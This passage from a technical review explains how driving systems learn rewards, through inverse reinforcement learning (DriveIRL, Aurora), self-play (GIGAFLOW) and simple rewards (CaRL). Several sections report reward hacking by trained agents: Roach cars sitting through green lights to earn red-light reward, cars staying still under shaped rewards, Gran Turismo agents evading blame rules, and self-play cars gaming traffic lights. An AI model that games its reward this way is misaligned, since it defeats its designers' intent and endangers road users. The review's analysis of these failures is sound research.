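P(human's choice) = exp(reward of that choice) / Σ exp(reward of a proposal),

where the sum runs only over the proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a reward of 2 to keeping speed, 1 to gentle braking and 0 to accelerating. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the human braked gently, training raises the reward for braking and lowers the other two, mostly the one for keeping speed.

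The short list removes the main computational difficulty of maximum entropy IRL, which is summing over every possible path. A car that could choose among five accelerations every fifth of a second would have about 10²¹ possible six-second plans. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this kind of sum with sweeps across a road map, and Finn and colleagues estimated it from a robot arm's attempts. DriveIRL can calculate its sum exactly by scoring about a hundred paths. It also doesn't need to find the best policy for every candidate reward. The proposals for a recorded scene stay the same throughout training, so DriveIRL only has to learn to predict which one the driver chose.

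A short list of paths may also limit reward hacking. When Ibarz and colleagues froze their learned Atari rewards and trained new policies on them, the policies learned strange behaviour that scored too highly. DriveIRL's reward is frozen too, but its planner can choose only among paths that follow the lane at a steady acceleration, which limits how it can exploit a mistake in the reward.

The disadvantage is that the engineers who write the proposals also influence the reward. A driver might keep her speed half the time and brake half the time, while the list has five nearly identical ways of keeping speed and one way of braking. If her choices to keep speed are spread evenly over the five, each gets a probability of 10%, while braking gets 50%. The car picks the most probable proposal, so it always brakes. Phan-Minh and colleagues aimed for varied proposals, which should reduce this problem.

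### From 556 hours of driving to a reward

The demonstrations came from skilled drivers of Motional's car in central Las Vegas. The researchers extracted 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours, and used three fifths of them for training. They were mainly interested in following traffic at a suitable speed and distance, so they removed lane changes and drives that strayed far from the lane. In about 90% of the scenarios the car went straight, and in 29% it did not move.

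With so many easy scenes, ordinary training could concentrate on situations the network already handles well. The researchers therefore multiplied the loss for each scene by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the network assigns to the human's choice. If P is 90%, the scene counts for 1% of its usual loss, and if P is 20%, it counts for 64%. Without this change, collisions in simulation rose from 0.1% to 0.4%.

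People don't drive at constant acceleration, so the human's exact path is not among the proposals, and the researchers used the nearest proposal as the demonstration. When they trained on the exact human path, the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55 and collisions rose to 1.2%. The network may have learned to recognise human paths by details that no proposal could reproduce, much as discriminators can recognise converted motion recordings by their sliding feet.

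They also started many training examples with the car slightly out of position or at the wrong speed, so the network could practice recovering from errors, which recordings of good driving seldom show. Without this practice, the share of simulated driving that was too close to the vehicle ahead rose from 1.5% to 5.5%.

The network has about 88,700 adjustable numbers, but the reward is a weighted sum of six scores, one for each group of features. The network processes each group separately, then adjusts that group's score based on the others. This lets the importance of one feature depend on another. For example, sudden braking can matter less when a crash is near. When the researchers stopped the features from influencing one another, collisions rose to 1.8%. Putting all the features into one simple network also worked worse.

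### What each feature contributes

The engineers had chosen the six groups of features by hand. To find out how much each group mattered, they removed one at a time, retrained the network and tested it on 1,000 scenarios. In each test, the car followed its planned path for ten seconds, replanning every fifth of a second. The safety and comfort scores run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average distance from the human's position, with a penalty for pointing in a different direction.

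| Feature removed | Safety | Comfort | Collisions | Too close | Distance from human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.29 |
| Time to collision | 0.865 | 0.790 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 2.68 |
| Gap to the vehicle ahead, and both speeds | 0.862 | 0.817 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.83 |
| Greatest jerk | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 2.20 |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 0.917 | 0.821 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.30 |
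| Continuity with the past second's motion | 0.901 | 0.697 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.91 |
| Speed relative to the limit | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.2% | 2.8% | 2.48 |

Time to collision is the most important feature for avoiding crashes. It is less useful in slow traffic, where a car can be dangerously close to the next bumper and still several seconds from touching it. The gap feature covers this case. Continuity with past motion has the largest effect on comfort, presumably because it makes the car less likely to switch to a different acceleration each time it plans.

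Phan-Minh and colleagues conclude that all six features are important. The evidence is weaker for some, since the difference between 0.1% and 0.5% is only a handful of scenarios. The larger effects show that the choice of features still matters when the weights are learned. Even with 334 hours of training data and a neural network, leaving out one feature could multiply collisions by about 50.

### Comparison with a traffic formula

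The main baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The final comparison used 3,000 scenarios not used in training.

| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Collisions | Too close | Distance from human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.20 |
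| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 3.96 |

DriveIRL was somewhat safer than the formula even without its filter, and drove much more like the person in the recording. The formula gave a more comfortable ride and made at least as much progress. Adding the filter improved DriveIRL's safety but slightly reduced its comfort and progress.

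DriveIRL was trained to drive like the human, but similarity to the human is a poor measure of good driving by itself. A car that never changed speed was closer to the human than the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula designed for following traffic, was, although the car had more than 30 times as many collisions. DriveIRL also differs from the formula in both its reward and how it generates paths, so a hand-tuned reward applied to the same proposed paths would have been a better test of what IRL added. Still, the formula is a stronger baseline than the hand-written driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, most of which had basic flaws.

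In the simulation, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than the human did, the vehicle behind may drive through it, so Phan-Minh and colleagues counted only collisions with vehicles in front. Replayed traffic also can't show whether another driver would make room. The simulator moves the car exactly along its chosen path instead of modelling the steering and brakes, which can exaggerate jerk. The researchers therefore regard the safety and comfort scores as lower limits on real performance.

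### Trials on the Las Vegas Strip

After tests in a more realistic simulator and on closed roads, the researchers took DriveIRL to the Strip, where it had to deal with dense traffic, sudden cut-ins and hotel entrances full of stopping cars. A trained operator sat in the car, ready to take over, and had to do so at construction zones and bus stops and when an emergency vehicle needed to pass, because the planner was not designed for those situations.

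Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles (80%). The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and the rules of the trial required the other takeovers. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles (about 81%), and the rules required every takeover.

These results are encouraging, but the two trials add up to only 15.7 autonomous miles, too few to estimate how often the car would crash or to show that the filter prevented anything. Videos from the researchers' wider testing also include failures. In one, another car cuts in sharply, the planner does not respond properly, and the operator takes over. In another, the operator intervenes at the end of a hard stop.

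Two of DriveIRL's road videos show smooth lane changes, even though its training data contained none. The generator can probably produce the movement without a reward for it, because the route specifies which lanes to use and the proposals lead the car back to that route. But the training data had no demonstrations for learning to judge whether a gap is large enough or whether another driver is willing to yield.

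### Proposals and rankings in Aurora's trucks

In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2024), uses changing lanes on a motorway as an example of a task that no simple set of logical statements can cover. Whether a driver should take a gap that would bring the vehicle too close to somebody else may depend on whether that person has slowed slightly to make room, and on how near the exit is.

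Trucks make the problem harder. Lee (2024), in *We could be months away from driverless semi trucks on Texas freeways*, explains that a driverless taxi on a quiet street can often stop and request remote help when it encounters something it can't interpret. A truck weighing up to 40 tons needs several seconds to stop from 65 miles per hour, and stopping in a motorway lane may cause a pile-up. The nearest safe place to stop may be a mile away. A reward that favours stopping whenever the risk is unclear would therefore be dangerous as well as unhelpful.

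Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how Aurora's system, the Aurora Driver, chooses its actions. Drew Bagnell, the company's chief scientist, helped to develop maximum margin planning, LEARCH and maximum entropy IRL. The system proposes a broad range of behaviours many times a second, ranks them and begins to follow the best one. As in DriveIRL, it proposes only movements that the vehicle can make.

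Aurora uses maximum entropy IRL to learn the reward for this ranking from expert driving, much as Motional did. Bagnell compares the ranking to a language model choosing the next word, with the traffic scene as the prompt and the proposals as the possible words. In both cases, assigning probabilities to the options is equivalent to assigning rewards.

Aurora adds hand-written requirements called *invariants*, which must hold whenever the truck is driving. The truck must stop at red lights and stay on the roadway, and it must not avoid one predicted collision by causing another. The simplest requirements restrict the proposals, and the ranking enforces the more complex ones.

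These rules depend on other parts of the software. Bagnell points out that an instruction to stay on the roadway is useless unless the truck's software can represent a roadway. He explains in *AI Transparency* (2024) that Aurora's engineers can check those parts separately, which helps them trace a failure to its cause. Suppose a truck fails to move at a green light. It may have missed the light, misread its colour, wrongly predicted that an approaching car would run a red light, or got all of this right but still ranked waiting above moving. Only the last is a fault in the ranking. With a single network that turns camera images into steering and braking, engineers would mostly have to retrain on more examples and hope that the problem went away.

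Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) report in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that real-world systems often use learning for higher-level decisions, such as which manoeuvre to make, and keep more predictable conventional methods underneath as a safeguard.

### Aurora's driverless miles

Aurora began commercial driverless trips in May 2025. A couple of weeks later, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked for an observer to return to the cab. Trucking Dive reported that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts, so the request is not evidence that the trucks drove badly. By late 2025, Aurora had recorded more than 100,000 driverless miles, evidently including trips with an observer on board.

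The total had reached nearly 440,000 miles before Aurora launched its second generation of trucks in July 2026, as reported in FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. These trucks do not need a human in the cab. They started on the route between Dallas and Houston (Lockridge, 2026). Aurora planned to extend them to its whole network, which then had ten driverless routes across the southern United States (Aurora, 2026).

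Aurora was aiming for 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) also mentions an agreement with Hirschbach, a large freight carrier, for 500 trucks with Aurora's system. Other manufacturers were moving more slowly. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Paccar still did not plan to remove drivers from its autonomous trucks, while Volvo expected to begin driverless operations in early 2027.

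These figures show that a company can use a learned reward in a commercial driverless vehicle, but they give little evidence of how much IRL contributes. Bagnell's account does not compare the system with one that uses a hand-written reward, with behavioural cloning or with the same system without its invariants. The truck's safety also depends on its sensors, maps, brakes and backup computers. The published design dates from 2024, so the system may have changed since.

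In one published safety exercise, Aurora simulated fatal collisions involving tractor-trailers that occurred on the Dallas to Houston route between 2018 and 2022, and concluded that none would have happened with the Aurora Driver in control. Lee advises giving this only limited weight because the exercise was theoretical and Aurora conducted it itself. Simulating past crashes also cannot reveal new kinds of crash that a driverless truck might cause. The 440,000 real miles provide some evidence about that, but fatal crashes are so rare per mile that even a much worse driver than the average trucker would probably have none over that distance.

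### Bad habits and missing emergencies

Human drivers make mistakes. Maximum entropy IRL can cope with occasional ones, but it can also make common ones more frequent. If drivers follow too closely in 10% of similar situations, a well-fitted model gives that choice a probability of about 10%, and a planner that takes the most probable proposal never follows too closely. But if drivers do it 60% of the time, the planner does it every time.

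Urmson gives the example of stop signs, which people often roll through. A system that imitates them would learn to do the same, and more recordings would strengthen the habit. Aurora therefore writes the hard rules of the road into its system, which learns only the parts of driving that the rules leave open. This works well for stop signs, where the law is clear, but it can't correct a common habit that is merely unwise, such as following a little too closely in heavy traffic.

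Motional's researchers addressed unsafe examples during training as well as on the road. In training, they removed proposals that might be unsafe before matching the human's path to the nearest one left. If the human had driven too close to the car in front, the network would learn from the nearest safe alternative. When they skipped this step, collisions in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. This is good evidence that copying the driver faithfully was not enough, even a skilled driver who had not crashed in any of the recordings.

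Emergencies are a different problem, because recordings of good driving contain very few of them. A reward fitted to those recordings provides little basis for deciding what a truck should do when a car approaches on the wrong side of the motorway. Bagnell adds that experts may also respond badly to such events, since they have never faced them either.

DriveIRL leaves the most urgent decisions to its filter, and left situations outside its scope to the human operator, so it doesn't have to learn how bad a crash is. In the audit by Knox and colleagues, hand-written rewards penalized crashes far too lightly. A filter needs no crash penalty, because no amount of comfort or progress can restore a proposal it has rejected. It still requires an estimate of what other road users will do, and an unsafe proposal that it fails to reject goes through to the ranking.

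Aurora uses invariants for some rare events, including wrong-way traffic and drivers who run red lights. It also creates dangerous scenes in simulation and has people label which behaviour is better. These labels provide the same kind of information as the comparisons of Atari clips that Christiano and colleagues collected. With them, Aurora can train the reward on situations that no expert has driven through, and the labellers have time to think. But the labellers may misjudge what a real truck could do, or prefer behaviour that only works because of a flaw in the simulation.

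Written rules for emergencies have some of the same problems as written rewards. Sony's engineers tried to define blame for collisions in Gran Turismo, and their racing program learned to get around each definition. A truck that ranks a limited set of proposals has far fewer chances to exploit a rule than a program trained for days under it, but it could still meet a case that the rule's author overlooked. For instance, staying on the roadway is almost always right, but leaving it might be the only way to avoid a head-on crash.

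Both companies therefore use human driving mainly to learn about ordinary traffic, where good demonstrations are plentiful and small mistakes are rarely disastrous. (Cars trained by self-play don't need recordings of crashes, because they can crash any number of times in simulation while driving among copies of themselves.) For rare and severe cases, engineers still have to decide in advance what the vehicle must never do, or what it should prefer.

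### Predicting other drivers

A planner also needs to predict what other people will do. DriveIRL predicts other cars with a cautious version of the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula it was also compared against in the tests. The formula treats all drivers alike, but some people slow down for a merging car and others close the gap. IRL can help by inferring a reward for each surrounding driver.

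Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, reduce this reward to a single unknown number, an angle α:

reward = cos α × driver's own reward + sin α × reward for others.

At 0 degrees the driver cares only about their own journey, at 45 degrees they care equally about themselves and others, and at 90 degrees they care only about others. The researchers specify what goes into the driver's own reward and the reward for others. The first might penalise departures from the desired speed, and the second might favour safe gaps and considerate lane changes.

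The program observes three seconds of a car's movement and uses the maximum entropy formula to estimate how probable each angle is. It updates the estimate as the car continues to move. A second network generates possible paths for the next five seconds, based on the estimated angle, the car's recent movement and the self-driving car's planned path. The planned path matters because another driver may react to it.

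Zhou and colleagues tested the method on recordings of American motorways (NGSIM) and German ones (HighD). They compared it with six other prediction methods, and the table shows the strongest of these. The first two measures count only the closest of several predicted paths.

| Error | SocialTraj, NGSIM | Best earlier method, NGSIM | SocialTraj, HighD | Best earlier method, HighD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
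| Average distance from the true path | 0.28 m | 0.35 m | 0.24 m | 0.31 m |
| Distance at the end of the path | 0.71 m | 0.88 m | 0.62 m | 0.76 m |
| Root mean square error at five seconds | 2.85 m | 3.33 m | 1.04 m | 1.75 m |

The average error fell by about a fifth on both sets of recordings. The first two rows make every method look better than it would on the road, where a car can't know which of several predictions will turn out to be the closest. The last row suggests that errors of a metre or more remain common at five seconds, which matters when a neighbouring car is only a lane away. The new method also uses a different kind of network from the other methods, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from IRL. Zhou and colleagues do report that removing the estimated angle made predictions worse.

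Their example of a merge shows how uncertain the inferred motives are. A driver travelling at about 16 metres per second wanted to move into a lane where another was doing about 7. The first driver was let in by the second, who stayed slow and whose estimated angle rose to about 135 degrees. The researchers interpret this as strong altruism. But cos 135° is negative, so under their formula the second driver would be trying to make their own journey worse.

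Heavy traffic is a simpler explanation for the slow speed. If the driver could not have gone faster, the recording gives little evidence of generosity, just as a driver who never had the chance to overtake tightly reveals little about how much risk they would accept. Within seconds of the merge, the road ahead cleared, the driver sped up and the estimated angle dropped to about 22 degrees. The driver may have suddenly become less generous, but the angle may simply have been tracking the car's speed. The estimate can still help predict where the car will be in five seconds, even if it is wrong about why the driver slowed down.

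## Driving learned from simple rewards and self-play

Motional and Aurora use human driving to learn how closely to follow and when to take a gap. People mostly make these choices to arrive without crashing, so a car whose reward covers only arriving and crashing might learn, with enough practice in simulation, that tailgating and forcing its way into a gap are risky. Nobody would then have to infer the value of a safe distance from recordings, and the car could learn from as many simulated crashes as it needed. But it would need far more practice, because such a reward gives it few hints.

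### Cars that practise among copies of themselves

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. It trains cars by *self-play*, in which they learn by driving among copies of themselves. One neural network controls up to 150 road users in each simulated world and learns from the experience of all of them. The training uses no human driving data.

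The researchers call the reward minimalistic, though it has ten terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 |
| Collision | Each collision, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed | 0 to −3 |
| Road edge | Leaving the road | 0 to −3 |
| Red light | Crossing the stop line | 0 to −1 |
| Comfort | Each limit on acceleration or jerk that the car exceeds | 0 to −0.1 |
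| Lane direction | Facing along the lane, per second | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane position | Staying near the centre, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Speed | Moving forward faster than 2.5 m/s, per second | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | Each second in reverse | −0.00025 to −0.0075 |
| Time | Each second spent moving | −0.000025 |

Where the table gives a range, the simulator picks a random weight for each car at the start of a run. One car may lose 3 points for a collision while another loses almost nothing, and a few may drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the car it controls but not those of the cars around it, so it has to cope with both cautious and reckless drivers. To make traffic less predictable, the researchers also made some cars briefly unable to detect others and had some brake hard for no reason.

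After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the reward weights, without retraining the car. Lowering the weight for red lights, for example, makes the car more willing to run them. The engineer still has to choose the weights, but can first see how the car drives with each setting.

### What a trillion steps taught

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and a trillion steps, counting each car's steps separately. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that training costs under $5 per million kilometres. At that rate, the full run costs less than $8,000.

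In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps of practice, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. They began to merge at about five billion steps, and by 100 billion every car got through reliably. The reward has no term for merging, so this is good evidence that scale can replace some detailed instructions.

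Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the network on three outside benchmarks without training it on any of them. CARLA uses designed routes and dangerous events, while nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded traffic.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, average over three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, with traffic that reacts | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

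The researchers devised the score in the Waymax row themselves, but the underlying figures are also good. The car collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for the best behavioural cloning system. The car's goals included the place where the recorded human ended up, which helped it somewhat. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that this can reveal which lane the human used.

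In a separate simulated test, the car drove among copies of itself with the weights set for caution and averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This isn't comparable with American drivers' average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, because the simulated car knew where nearby vehicles were and every other driver was an equally cautious copy.

### Why a simpler reward scaled better

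CaRL, developed at the University of Tübingen, has an even shorter reward. Earlier researchers had found that simple rewards worked on empty roads but gave too little guidance in traffic, so they added more terms. In Roach, a popular system for CARLA, hand-written rules calculate the car's ideal speed, position and direction at each moment, and the reward measures how closely the car matches them.

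This led to a form of reward hacking. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some cars learned to sit through the green light and collect the reward for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this, but still slowed down as they approached green lights.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced all this with

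reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

Progress is the percentage of the route completed in one step. Each p is 1 unless the car commits a minor infraction such as speeding, which lowers it below 1. A serious infraction ends the run, and T subtracts 1 if the infraction was a collision or running a red light. If a car completes 0.1% of its route while speeding, and the factor for speeding is 0.5, it earns 0.05. It can't earn the other 0.05 later, because the whole route is worth only 100.

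The researchers compared the two rewards at different *batch sizes*, meaning the number of simulator steps the algorithm averages over for each update. The figures are CARLA driving scores, calculated as the share of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's simple reward | 21 | 38 |

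With the larger batch, the shaped reward produced cars that stayed still on many routes. Suppose a car can earn 1 point each for speed, position and direction. A car parked in the middle of its lane earns 2, for position and direction. A beginner that drives at the right speed but steers badly earns 1, so it does better to stop, even though a good driver would earn 3. Small batches give noisy updates, which can move the program away from stopping. Larger batches reduce that noise, and Jaeger and colleagues suspect that this is why the cars got stuck. The simple reward multiplies the car's progress, so a stationary car earns nothing.

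Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. With the simple reward, increasing training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the batch size to 16,384 raised the driving score from 31 to 64. The researchers did not train with the shaped reward for 300 million steps, so the evidence that it scales badly comes from the test with two batch sizes.

| Planner | CARLA | nuPlan, replayed traffic | nuPlan, reacting traffic |
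| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaRL | 64 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Roach, with its published settings | 22 | – | – |
| Best imitation planner | 62 | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Best hand-written planner | 73 | 92.8 | 92.1 |

(These CARLA routes have faster traffic than the ones GIGAFLOW drove, so the two systems' CARLA scores are not comparable.)

Roach runs only in CARLA, so the shaped reward has no nuPlan score. The 42-point gap in CARLA also exaggerates the reward's effect, since better training settings alone raised Roach's score from 22 to 33. The hand-written planner still did best in CARLA, but it had an unfair advantage because the simulator gave it the type of each upcoming dangerous event.

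### Imitation with a safety reward

A car can also learn ordinary driving from people and use a written reward only for danger. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo found that behavioural cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They altered recorded drives so that the car collided or left the road, and added written penalties for both. The resulting model drove a real car.

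Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined cloning with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their program maximises

return + λ × log-probability of the human's actions,

where λ sets the importance of imitation. The reward has only two terms. The collision term is zero when the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away and falls to −1 as the gap closes. The road term falls from 0 to −2 as the car moves from a metre inside the edge to a metre outside it. Everything else about good driving has to come from the recordings.

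The researchers used another model to estimate which scenes were most likely to cause a collision or near miss. They trained each method on the hardest 10% and counted a failure if the car hit something or left the road within ten seconds.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
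| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The adversarial method is a relative of GAIL, so this is a fairly direct comparison with learning a reward from people. On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the adversarial method. Over all scenes, the two failed about equally often, and the adversarial method drove farther. One would expect these results if human recordings are enough for ordinary traffic and a written penalty helps mainly where recordings are scarce.

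The combined method was also slower than the human because its reward doesn't encourage progress. Jaeger and colleagues object that a parked car would be optimal under this reward if other traffic reacted to it. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress increased the distance covered without much loss of safety, while a large one made the results worse, so they too had to choose a weight.

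As in DriveIRL's tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method and found that 15 happened because the car had left the human driver's path and a replayed road user ran into it, so the real failure rate could be lower.

Newer work applies a similar compromise to self-play, because copies can learn conventions that people don't share. At an unmarked junction, they might all learn that the faster car goes first. This works among the copies but fails when one of them meets a person who expects it to give way. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained only to maximise a reward may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people. It uses a large model of human driving to give the cars an extra reward for human-like behaviour, which comes from recordings, much like the style reward for legged robots. *Human-like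 autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also adds a small amount of human data to self-play.

### Choices that a short reward leaves to people

The newer rewards in GIGAFLOW and CaRL both look poor by the risk-tolerance test that Knox and colleagues applied to older driving rewards. GIGAFLOW's most cautious weights subtract 4 for a crash at 10 metres per second and add 1 for reaching a destination. If we ignore the smaller terms and any waypoints, a car that crashed on one trip in five would score the same as one that never set off. CaRL's reward gives 49 for a crash halfway along the route and 0 for staying parked.

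The trained cars are much safer than this suggests because caution loses them little reward in a simulator. For a GIGAFLOW car close to its goal, waiting ten seconds lowers the discounted reward by about 0.03, while a crash lowers it by about 5, including the lost goal. Waiting is therefore better if it removes a crash risk greater than about 1 in 150. A skilled car in a simulator may rarely have to choose between waiting and taking a risk smaller than that. A real car, with imperfect sensors and unfamiliar drivers around it, might have to do so often, and most passengers would want it to wait.

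People now make some of the design decisions in the simulator instead of the reward. GIGAFLOW's designers limited red lights to ten seconds during training, because a car that discounts future rewards might otherwise learn to run longer ones. They report that the cars still waited at longer lights in the benchmarks.

Such details are easy to get wrong. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of a real city, using a different type of network (a transformer). Their cars scored lower than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. The researchers traced the gap to failures including reward hacking at traffic lights and a reward that gave the cars no reason to stop at stop signs. More training would not fix either fault, because the cars were doing what their reward encouraged.

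Courtesy is even harder to include in the reward. Each GIGAFLOW car maximises its own reward, so it lets another car merge if that helps it avoid a collision or a traffic jam, but another driver's delay doesn't itself lower that reward. Comfort does have a reward term, with limits on acceleration and jerk that the designers chose. Jaeger and colleagues set wide comfort limits for CARLA because they had no human reference values for its simulated cars, and they warn that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

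Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the reward weights until their car drives like a recorded good driver, which would amount to IRL with a short list of features. The GIGAFLOW network has already learned to drive under a range of weights, so researchers would not have to train a new policy for each candidate reward. Self-play could therefore complement IRL by reducing the computation it needs.

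### Benchmarks are written objectives too

Benchmark scores, like rewards, are formulas that people write. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan does not penalise it, and running the light can raise the score because nuPlan rewards progress and penalises hard braking. A car that did well on both benchmarks would not necessarily obey traffic laws.

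Jaeger and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on training with the benchmark's own scoring formula. They rewrote CaRL's reward to use nuPlan's weights for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, and doubled the amount of training. The score rose by about 2.5 points, to 93.9 in replayed traffic and 93.1 in reacting traffic, ahead of the best hand-written planner. In early experiments on CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse because the cars could again earn points by not moving.

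Recorded human drives score 93.5 in nuPlan when the surrounding traffic is replayed but only 80.3 when it reacts, because a recording can't respond to the traffic around it. Beating the human score therefore does not show that a planner drives better than a person.

Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic comes closer to measuring human-like behaviour. It scores a system by how probable real road users' movements are under its simulations. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best listed system trained on human data and 0.72 for the human recordings themselves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues consider this surprisingly human-like for a system trained without such data. But a policy that keeps everyone still scores 0.50, and every listed system trained on recordings matched human speeds better than GIGAFLOW did.

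### From simulation to public roads

GIGAFLOW, CaRL and the planner of Lu and colleagues drove only in simulation in these studies, which therefore don't show whether they can handle public traffic. Sisask and colleagues hope eventually to use their cars in the city whose map was used for training. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the company uses self-play in training autonomous trucks because the most dangerous encounters are too rare to learn from on the road. This shows commercial interest in self-play, but not how well a truck trained this way drives among people. By contrast, DriveIRL and Aurora's trucks have used learned rewards on public roads.

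This doesn't show that self-play would fail there. Hu and colleagues explain that a policy can work perfectly in a simulator and fail on the road because of subtle differences in sensor noise, the vehicle's handling and other people's behaviour. GIGAFLOW adds random errors to a car's movements and hides some of its surroundings, but otherwise gives it the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. A real car has to work these out from cameras and other sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues propose combining self-play with training on recorded human driving, and adding realistic camera images, which would need much more computing power.
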